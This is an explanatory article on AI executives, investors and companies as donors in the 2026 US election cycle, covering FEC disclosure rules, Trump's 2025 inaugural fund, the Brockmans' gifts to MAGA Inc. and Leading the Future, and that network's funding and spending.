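# AI executives and investors as political donors in the 2026 US election cycle

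## How the gifts are reported, and the 2025 inaugural donations

During the 2026 US election cycle, the reporting period from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026, a small group of AI executives, investors and companies joined the largest donors in federal politics. Some of them had hardly given before. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had never made a federal gift above $2,700 until September 2025, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. That autumn, he and his wife Anna gave $50 million.

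Most of what the public knows about this money comes from the fundraising and spending reports that political committees file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them. How much the reports reveal depends on how a donor gives.

### The routes and their rules

| Route | Limit on a gift | Who may give | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per person per election | Individuals and ordinary PACs, but not companies | Donor's name and sum above $200 |
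| Company PAC | $5,000 per person a year | Mainly the company's own staff | Donor's name and sum above $200 |
| Super PAC | None | Individuals, companies, unions, nonprofits | Donor's name and sum above $200 |
| Hybrid PAC | $5,000 a year into one account, none into the other | Individuals and PACs for the limited account; as for a super PAC for the other | Donor's name and sum above $200 |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | None | Anyone | Generally no donor names |
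| Inaugural committee | None | Individuals, companies, unions | Name, address, date and sum from $200 up |

The limit on gifts to a candidate applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give one candidate $7,000 over the cycle. Brockman's $2,700 gift to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016 was the most the law then allowed for a single election. A company may not give its own money to a candidate, but it may set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects money from its staff and gives it to candidates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, registered a PAC called AnthroPAC in April 2026. Employees pay in voluntarily, and the PAC plans to support candidates of both parties, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

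Donors who want to spend millions usually turn to a super PAC, which may take gifts of any size and spend them on advertisements that openly support or oppose a candidate. The legal name for such spending is an independent expenditure. A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. The main one supporting President Trump is MAGA Inc. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, calculated in *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) that donors of $1 million or more had supplied 96 percent of its money. A hybrid PAC keeps two bank accounts. It can give to candidates from one, which is subject to contribution limits, and uses the other as a super PAC would.

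A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, may do some political work as long as this is not its "primary" activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. These groups appeal to donors who want privacy because they generally don't have to name their donors publicly, as the fourth column of the table shows.

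Unlike all of these, an inaugural committee pays for a president's inauguration events rather than trying to influence an election. The president-elect appoints it. Foreign nationals may not donate to it, and it must report its donors within 90 days of the ceremony, according to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*.

The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, but at the start of December 2026 its website listed only two sitting commissioners. Committees still file reports, though those that file incorrectly currently face little risk of enforcement by the agency.

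The route a gift takes affects how it is reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC in the Public First network, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. The super PAC had to list Amodei by name, and the Washington Examiner reported the gift from the July 2026 filings in *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

A company can fund a super PAC indirectly by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which publishes no donor list and then gives to the super PAC. The super PAC must name the nonprofit as its donor, but the company's name appears nowhere in the FEC's records. Securing American Greatness, a nonprofit that backed Trump's 2024 campaign, gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million in 2025, and the Brennan Center notes that nobody outside the nonprofit knows who funds it. The filings don't show whether any of that money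 came from an AI company. Voluntary announcements only partly fill this gap. Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action, but Transformer found that news outlets then wrongly assumed the gift would pay for election campaigning.

### Reading the totals

The amount a political group announces can exceed the donations it has disclosed. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). By April 2026 it claimed $125 million, while its committees had disclosed $50 million in donations, the only part of the total with names and dates attached. Both figures can be accurate, because donors may pledge a sum and pay it in instalments, and the network also has a 501(c)(4) arm whose income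 does not appear in FEC filings.

Adding together the receipts of all the committees in a network counts transfers between them twice. If a donor gives $10 million to one super PAC, which passes $4 million to an affiliate, the first committee reports $10 million in receipts and the affiliate reports $4 million. The total is $14 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. Both AI networks work through several committees, so this error is easy to make. A reader can avoid it by excluding every receipt that came from another committee in the same network.

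Every report also stops at a cut-off date. Transformer's tracker page *AnthroPAC* (2026) gives the PAC's fundraising as $403,937 up to 14 October 2026, and its gifts to candidates as $198,250 up to 1 December. Because the dates differ, subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much money the PAC has left. Starting dates matter as well. NOTUS put MAGA Inc.'s fundraising at more than $289 million for the calendar year 2025, while the Brennan Center, publishing within weeks of NOTUS, counted from the November 2024 election and put it at $305 million.

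### What the two sides want

Much of the AI money in this cycle relates to who should write the rules for AI. Leading the Future wants one national rulebook to override separate state AI laws, which is known legally as preemption. At its launch, its two leaders, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, accused their opponents of wanting to "erect a patchwork of regulation" and to slow AI down at the expense of American workers. The network also argues that the US needs light rules to stay ahead of China. Public First and its donors want stronger safeguards, whether in state law or in a demanding federal one. A strict national law could in principle provide both uniformity and protection, so the dispute is over a federal law that would cancel the state rules and put little in their place.

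### Trump's 2025 inaugural committee

The first case slightly predates the 2026 cycle. Technology companies began donating to the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee within weeks of Trump's election win in November 2024. The committee paid for the events around the swearing-in on 20 January 2025.

The committee filed its first report on 20 April 2025, the legal deadline. Deccan Herald's *Trump raised $239 million for inauguration, more than doubling his own record* took its total from that filing and counted about 140 people and companies that had given at least $1 million. The committee filed an amended version on 31 July. This *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) lists $246,810,420.15 in donations and $6,230,697.38 in refunds, for a net total of $240,579,722.77. Most of the variation in published totals is probably due to whether they are gross or net and whether they use the April or July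 version.

The refunds show how the rules work in practice. On 16 January 2025 the committee recorded $250,000 from a donor named Hong Kong Win Go Fund Management, with no address, and on 4 February it returned the money. It gave no reason for that refund, but it attached a general statement that it had safeguards against impermissible foreign money.

These are the main AI-related entries. They include the chipmakers because AI is their largest growth market. Oklo develops small nuclear reactors and hopes to power data centres.

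| Donor | Kind of gift | Sum | Date received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Personal | $1,000,000 | 13 December 2024 |
| Perplexity AI | Company | $1,000,000 | 13 December 2024 |
| Amazon | Company | $1,000,000 | 23 December 2024 |
| Meta | Company | $1,000,000 | 30 December 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Company | $1,000,000 | 3 January 2025 |
| Google | Company | $1,000,000 | 6 January 2025 |
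| Micron | Company | $1,000,000 | 8 January 2025 |
| Nvidia | Company | $1,000,000 | 13 January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Company | $750,000 | $500,000 on 13 January and $250,000 on 28 January 2025 |
| Oklo | Company | $250,000 | 23 December 2024 |
| Anthropic | Company | $50,000 | 8 January 2025 |

Together the eleven donors gave $9.05 million, a little under 4 percent of the net total. None of them gave nearly as much as the top donors, such as Pilgrim's Pride, a chicken producer that gave $5 million.

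Two entries in the inaugural committee's records correct news coverage from the time. The Verge's *Lawmakers press Meta, Apple, Google, and others on massive Trump donations* listed Microsoft among the companies that had given $1 million, but the committee recorded $750,000. Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will 'lead our country into the age of AI'* (2024), an Associated Press story, had a headline that presented OpenAI as the donor, but the article described a personal donation by Altman. The article was right, and OpenAI does not appear among the committee's donors as a company.

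Filings show that in 2021 Microsoft gave President Biden's inaugural committee $500,000, Google $337,500 and Amazon $276,509, while Meta and OpenAI gave nothing, according to The Verge. Four years later, Google gave roughly three times as much as it had in 2021, Amazon about three and a half times as much, and Microsoft one and a half times as much. Nover's *AI companies splash the cash around for Trump's inauguration fund* repeats a report that Biden took no money from technology companies, but the 2021 filings show this is wrong.

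These gifts look less like a rush towards Trump when compared with the growth of the whole fund. *Trump raised record-breaking $240 million for inauguration, filings reveal* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that Biden's committee raised $62 million for a ceremony held during the pandemic, and that Trump's first committee raised $107 million in 2017. The 2025 fund was nearly four times the size of Biden's. Google's and Amazon's gifts grew at about the same rate as the fund, and Microsoft's grew more slowly. Meta's increase from nothing to $1 million stands out more, as does the number of companies that gave the same round sum.

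Some donors briefly explained their gifts. Altman, who had long given to Democrats, said that Trump would lead the country into the age of AI and that he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead". Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, wanted the company to "be a good partner to the administration". Nover suggested less flattering motives, saying that federal contracts were at stake and that AI companies wanted above all to avoid strict regulation.

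Critics argued that a gift to an inaugural committee comes too late to help the candidate win, so a donor who wants something in return can only want it from the new government. On 17 January 2025 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, wrote to the heads of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Uber. In the release *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts to Trump's Inaugural Fund* (2025), Warren's office said the gifts raised "questions about corruption and the influence of corporate money". The senators pointed to the Biden administration's scrutiny of large technology firms and suspected the companies of donating to end it. They asked each company why, when and how it had decided to give.

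Public Citizen, a watchdog group that tracked the donors' conflicts of interest, gave more weight to fear. It observed that some of the biggest donors had criticised Trump for years and now seemed afraid of retribution. Both explanations could be true, and a list of names and sums does not show why each donor gave. The law also does not require an inaugural committee to report how it spent the money it raised.

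Altman replied publicly on the day of the senators' letter, writing on X, "funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats", as The Hill reported in *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation*. He added that the gift was personal and that "my company did not make a decision". The committee's report supports Altman's account of who paid. Apple's Tim Cook also gave personally, according to Axios in *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025). Altman's reply does little to address the senators' larger worry, because the cause he had named in December, keeping America ahead in AI, is also his company's business.

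## Greg and Anna Brockman's gifts to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future

In September 2025, nine months after Altman gave $1 million, his colleague Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. The same autumn they gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which says they promised another $25 million for 2026. By the end of June 2026 the second payment had not arrived, and Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more.

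### Who gave what

News outlets have differed on who gave the $25 million to MAGA Inc. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) and many other reports credited the full $25 million to Greg Brockman, leaving out Anna. The most exact account is Lubin's *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*, which relayed an NBC News analysis of FEC records showing that Greg and Anna each gave $12.5 million on the same day. The Brennan Center likewise wrote that the two gave $25 million "together".

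Together, the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. more than the investor Jeffrey Yass, whose gifts the Brennan Center put at $16 million. Greg Brockman alone gave less, so he ranks below Yass when donors are listed individually.

*OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million to protect the home* (Lake, 2026), a Fortune article about the couple's donation to save land near a bald eagle nest, contains a larger error. Lake wrote that each spouse gave MAGA Inc. $25 million and cited the Brennan Center, whose figure was for both of them. Lake also wrote that the couple put $50 million into Leading the Future in 2026, which probably combines what they paid in 2025 with what they had only pledged. These figures add up to $100 million, but the article also quotes a report in The Information that the couple had given about $75 million. The paid gifts total $50 million, or $75 million with the unpaid pledge.

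Accounts of Greg Brockman's earlier giving also differ, though by much less. Besides the $2,700 for Clinton, which NOTUS dates to September 2016, Lubin names a gift of about the same size to Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman, in 2018. The gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, summarising a WIRED interview, reported that his largest earlier donation was $5,400 to Clinton's campaign. Both Clinton figures could be right if he gave $2,700 for the primary and $2,700 for the general election. The couple's gift to MAGA Inc. was several thousand times larger than either figure.

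### The gift in proportion

MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December 2025. The Brockmans supplied nearly a quarter of it, according to Schouten in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. The next two donors were Foris Dax, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com and gave $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov, who gave $11 million, according to Singh in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*.

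The couple's share of MAGA Inc.'s receipts falls to under 9 percent over all of 2025, because the group had raised well over half of its $289 million before July. Foris Dax was the largest donor, with $30 million. By mid-July 2026 the Wisconsin billionaire Diane Hendricks had matched the Brockmans' $25 million, according to The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026). In a running tally for the 2026 elections, Public Citizen counted $56.2 million to MAGA Inc. from cryptocurrency companies, far more than the couple gave.

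No other AI executive is known to have given MAGA Inc. nearly as much as the Brockmans. Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis firm Palantir, gave $1 million in December 2024, just before the 2026 cycle began. Four months later Palantir won a $30 million contract from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, though it had worked for federal agencies for years. The Brennan Center mentions Sam Altman among AI interests that had given "millions more", but its count included the inaugural fund, which received Altman's $1 million. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees in 2025, the most of any individual according to NOTUS. Musk also owns large stakes in car and rocket companies, so counting all of that as AI money would be misleading.

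MAGA Inc. courted the AI industry. Public Citizen's *MEMO*, written in the week the committee's mid-2025 report was due, describes a "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" hosted by Trump at $1.5 million a plate. FEC reports list gifts but not dinner guests, so they cannot show who paid to attend.

### What became of the money

MAGA Inc. spent very little for months after the Brockmans donated. The table shows its cash through 2026, starting from $304.4 million on 1 January.

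| Up to | Received in 2026 | Spent in 2026 | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | $8.1 million | $0.2 million | $312.3 million |
| 31 July | $111.6 million | $12.5 million | $403.5 million |
| 14 October | $160.4 million | $300.5 million | $164.3 million |
| 23 November | $170.3 million | $471.2 million | $3.5 million |

The July figures come from MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026). The last row comes from MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on 3 December. The October row is that report's totals for the year minus its figures for the six weeks it covers.

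In its December report, MAGA Inc. entered zero on the line for contributions for the whole year. It put all $170.3 million under "other federal receipts", a line whose printed examples are dividends and interest. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for February gives a possible reason, since it lists $1 million from HealthEquity Trust Company on that same line with the label "non-contribution".

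A hybrid PAC would use this label for money in its unlimited account, because the law reserves "contribution" for money subject to limits. The entries suggest that MAGA Inc. is set up as a hybrid PAC, although the Brennan Center and most reporters call it a super PAC. It operated like a super PAC in 2026, reporting no contributions to candidates. The line also includes interest on MAGA Inc.'s savings, which came to $1.1 million in January and February alone, so its receipts slightly exceed the donations it received.

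MAGA Inc. then passed most of the money to other committees. Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*, found that it had given $265 million to No Going Back PAC, which formed only in September, and around $61.5 million to Safety & Affordability PAC. Those two groups account for more than two-thirds of MAGA Inc.'s spending in 2026. MAGA Inc. itself reported only $42.4 million in independent expenditures, including $7.2 million against James Talarico, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas.

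Nobody can trace the Brockmans' $25 million to particular spending, because it was mixed with other donors' money in a common pool, where it stayed for most of a year. The pool failed as an attempt to keep Republicans in control of Congress. Greenwood reports that Democrats are about to hold 56 Senate seats and their largest House majority since 1990. But the election result is a poor measure of success if a donor mainly wanted goodwill from the president, who stays in office until January 2029.

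### Brockman's reasons and the critics' inference

Greg Brockman explained the gifts on X on 31 December 2025. He wrote that he and Anna had started "getting involved politically" that year to support "policies that advance American innovation" and dialogue between the government and the technology sector. He praised Trump for a "willingness to engage directly with the AI community". He argued that the US had to work with the people building AI both to develop it responsibly and to stay competitive.

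In a February 2026 interview with WIRED, Brockman said he was spending more on politics because the public was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. Polling supports his premise. Pew found in September 2025 that 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned about it. Brockman presented himself as an apolitical founder with one cause, AI, which he called "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created".

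That explanation fits the gift to Leading the Future better than the one to MAGA Inc. A donor who cares only about AI has reason to fund a network that backs candidates of both parties based on their AI positions. MAGA Inc. supports Trump's whole programme, including matters Brockman would rather avoid. When WIRED asked him about two people whom federal agents had killed in Minnesota in January, he answered that "AI is a uniting technology" and did not address the killings. A single-issue donor might still fund MAGA Inc. because the president has more power over federal AI policy than any member of Congress, but the gift would then be meant to please him, which is close to what the critics allege.

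The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* noted that OpenAI stood to gain from looser rules and from the administration's plan to regulate AI federally instead of leaving it to the states. The Brennan Center called MAGA Inc.'s fundraising an example of Trump's "transactional style of governing". It listed donors who had received personal benefits, such as Benjamin Landa, who gave $5 million and became ambassador to Hungary.

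The order of events matters here:

- On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.
- On 23 July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding.
- In September the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc.
- On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
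- On 2 January 2026 news outlets reported the gift from a new FEC filing.

The administration was already working against state AI laws before the Brockmans gave, so their money cannot have started the policy. It could have encouraged the White House to go further, and the December order did go further than the July plan. But the order is also what one would expect from an administration that had lost in Congress and still opposed those laws. The dates fit both explanations, so telling them apart would require evidence that the gift changed a decision, such as messages between donors and officials.

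The public also learned of the gift three weeks after the order, so while officials were drafting it, nobody outside could have raised the possible conflict of interest.

Brockman's case also differs from Landa's because an ambassadorship goes to one person, whereas weaker state AI laws would help every large AI company, including those whose leaders gave MAGA Inc. nothing. That makes a simple exchange less likely, though a donor could still buy general influence. Brockman and his critics agree that the gift was related to Trump's AI policy, but he describes it as support for a policy he already liked, while they suspect it also bought access.

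### The dispute inside OpenAI

The gift to Leading the Future caused Brockman more trouble at work. By spring 2026 the network was spending heavily against candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, and some OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In a May interview, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions.

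The same month, employees confronted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a meeting one of them described as tense. They wanted the company to state its relationship with the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the response to staff. In it, OpenAI said that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It also said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct the network or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

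Some employees were relieved by the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who strongly disliked much of what he had heard about the network, welcomed it. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that staff could now show it to people working in Congress.

Transformer then reported, as the statement had not, that Lehane was among the people who had advised on creating Leading the Future, its allied super PACs and its 501(c)(4) arm, Build American AI. It also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, which is suggestive but does not confirm it. OpenAI replied that Lehane had given advice when the super PAC was starting and had no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a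 very general way".

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, part of the network, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with the two leaders. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that neither the network nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI and that the two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

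Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, but his messages show how hard it is to separate a personal gift from the company when the donor helps run it. Brockman himself had tied the donations to OpenAI's broader mission, according to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of the WIRED interview. FEC records can be used to check only part of the denials, because a company gift to the super PAC would appear there under OpenAI's name, but one to Build American AI would not.

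Transformer also noted that the network's positions had begun to change along with OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, after OpenAI did. This could be a sign of influence, or a practical adjustment because the bill had already passed by then.

Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

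Brockman did not announce the change publicly. In February Leading the Future had told The New York Times that the second $25 million would come in the first quarter of 2026, but nothing arrived in that quarter or the next. In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool money for a rival super PAC. The Times did not publish Brockman's message until 30 September. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributed the change to intense backlash, and the rival group credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's words support the claim of pressure from inside, but they don't show that he had changed his mind about AI regulation, and "at this time" leaves him free to give again.

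On 29 September, the day before the Times story, Trump published a voluntary AI safety accord signed by six technology leaders. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reported that five were chief executives and that Brockman signed for OpenAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, confirm the date and the six companies. The accord asks AI developers to set up internal safety controls under a dedicated team, hire outside auditors and form independent board committees to oversee the work. Several of the companies' practices already match it.

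Dario Amodei signed the same document as Brockman, though he and his company had given money to groups campaigning for stronger AI safeguards. Brockman's signature is therefore not clear evidence of a return on his $25 million.

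## Andreessen, Horowitz and the other investors behind Leading the Future

The Brockmans' $25 million made up a third of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had received by the end of March 2026. Almost all the rest, $50 million, came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests heavily in AI companies.

### How the network works

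The network's main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, mostly collects large gifts and passes them to two other super PACs: Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. By early June 2026 the main super PAC had made no independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. It had paid out $24.4 million by 31 March, including $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

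Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or attack their record on AI. NOTUS explains that if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to report its total fundraising to the tax authorities each year.

According to Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White, the network copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Andreessen Horowitz was also one of Fairshake's main funders in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving to friendly candidates in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit almost immediately. Other lawmakers could see the risk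 of supporting stricter rules even if Fairshake spent nothing against them.

The ads do not always mention AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House and a lawyer for Elon Musk. The ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination.

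### What the network and its investors want

In January 2026 the network's leaders warned lawmakers against "demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind". In April they said they would back candidates committed to a national framework for AI that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities". NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Two attempts in Congress to limit those laws had failed in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, which gave the network a reason to try to get different members elected.

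Leading the Future and Public First differ less than the spending suggests. A news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that both networks accept some safeguards, overlap on protecting children online, and are not complete opposites even on overriding state laws.

In July 2024, a year before the network began, Andreessen and Horowitz explained their politics in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They wrote that "Bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech", their term for start-ups. They also wanted American technological supremacy treated as a political issue equal to any other.

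The argument has some force, since a start-up with two lawyers would have more trouble than Google following fifty sets of state rules. But the network doesn't represent only small companies. Its other main donors are the president of OpenAI and his wife, and OpenAI is valued at close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Venture investors also profit when their start-ups grow large, so a16z's interests overlap with those of the biggest AI companies more than the phrase "Little Tech" implies.

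### Who paid

The table lists the known gifts to the network's federal super PACs up to 31 March 2026. It leaves out the same donors' gifts to other committees.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz, through their firm | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 | 22 August 2025 |
| Perplexity AI | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 | 12 September 2025 |
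| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 | 12 September 2025 |
| Ron Conway, venture capitalist | Think Big | $500,000 | Between 15 October and 31 December 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, company of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 | By 31 December 2025 |
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 | January to March 2026 |

The first gift was a single $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management. Leading the Future's FEC report lists that payment, then lists half of it under Andreessen's name and half under Horowitz's, with the label "partnership attribution". Adding the company's line to the founders' lines counts the $25 million twice. The report lists Perplexity as "Perplex AI Inc.", so a search for its usual name could miss it.

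The main super PAC had received $75.54 million by 31 March, according to Transformer's tracker. Andreessen, Horowitz, their venture capital firm and the Brockmans, a married couple, supplied $75 million of that, or 99.3 percent. The remaining $540,000 was Perplexity's gift and about $440,000 that seems to be bank interest.

Conway and Lonsdale gave far less, and to the arms that work with one party. Giving this way lets donors who like the network's AI policy but dislike one of the parties avoid funding that party's candidates.

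New money almost stopped in the spring. The main super PAC began April with $51.1 million and sent $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, which should have left $31.1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) says it reported $31.5 million at the end of June. Its new receipts exceeded its running costs by only about $0.4 million and did not include the Brockmans' promised second payment. The whole network had $34 million in its latest reports before 26 October. Its post-election reports, covering the period up to 23 November, were due on 3 December.

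### The $125 million claim

In January 2026 the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The main super PAC reported $50.3 million for that period. Adding the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale, and leaving out transfers within the network, brings the total to about $51.1 million, which is $74 million less than the network announced.

The network's announced total included its nonprofits as well as its super PACs, which explains some of the difference. The network also said it had $70 million in cash, while Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) counted $49.6 million in the filings. The other $20 million or so was presumably in Build American AI.

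Pledges could explain most of the rest. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the network expected $25 million from the Brockmans. If the January figure already included both sums, they would account for $50 million of the gap and leave $24 million for the nonprofit, close to the amount the cash figures suggest. This match doesn't prove that the network counted this way.

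In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, about $15 million above the January figure. Its main super PAC had received $25 million between the two announcements, so the January total probably already included at least part of that money as a pledge. If that total also included the Brockmans' second $25 million, the network had announced money that it still had not received by the end of June.

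NOTUS also reported that the main super PAC gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025, but the super PAC's filing contradicts this. The super PAC paid out $11 million that year, $10 million of it to other political committees, which leaves too little for a $5 million gift.

### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report the recipients of their spending as well as their donors. Most of the network's spending in 2026 went to two newly created companies in Delaware. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, reports that American Mission paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group and Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered ad production, airtime, consulting and other work.

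Almost everything Think Big spent seems to have gone to one company, Lantern. Those payments exceeded the $20.5 million that Think Big is known to have received by the end of June.

Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC in May alleging that the arrangement breaks the rule requiring committees to disclose the consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay. Shanna Ports, a lawyer there, said the mix of expenses suggested that the companies might be hiding the real suppliers, who perhaps "don't want to be identified in FEC reports".

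Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept but had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. One firm can do many kinds of work for a client, so the complaint would be much stronger with evidence that the two companies mainly passed the money on to others. Their bank records or contracts could show whether they did. The FEC has the power to demand these documents, but it doesn't have enough commissioners to open an investigation.

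### AI money outside the network

Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4) backed by David Sacks, a venture investor and White House adviser. It planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported a pledge of about $100 million, which public filings may never confirm.

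Elon Musk of xAI, the largest individual donor of 2025, differs from Leading the Future on AI rules. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that much of the industry opposed. America PAC, the super PAC he founded that year, spent $86.7 million on general election races that had been called by mid-November 2026, but only 1 percent of that backed winners, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. These figures do not show how much of the money came from Musk.

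Totals for the whole cycle differ widely because they measure different things:

| Total | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Early November 2026 |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and leading individuals to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits | 29 September 2026 |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | 13 November 2026 |
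| $526.6 million | All tracked political gifts from AI and cryptocurrency companies and individuals | October 2026 |

The $180 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center and includes gifts from Anthropic, so it is not the total spent to weaken AI rules. The other three figures come from White's work, the largest from her tracker, *Tech Influence Watch*. White warns there that money given, raised and spent is the same money at different stages, so adding those amounts would count it more than once.

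### The general election

Leading the Future spent the most on a primary, opposing the New York Democrat Alex Bores, who lost. After that it became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The figure includes spending by Public First as well as Leading the Future, but not any issue ads from nonprofits such as Build American AI.

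By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election. About $2.3 million of that, or 31 percent, had gone to competitive races, all of it for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina.

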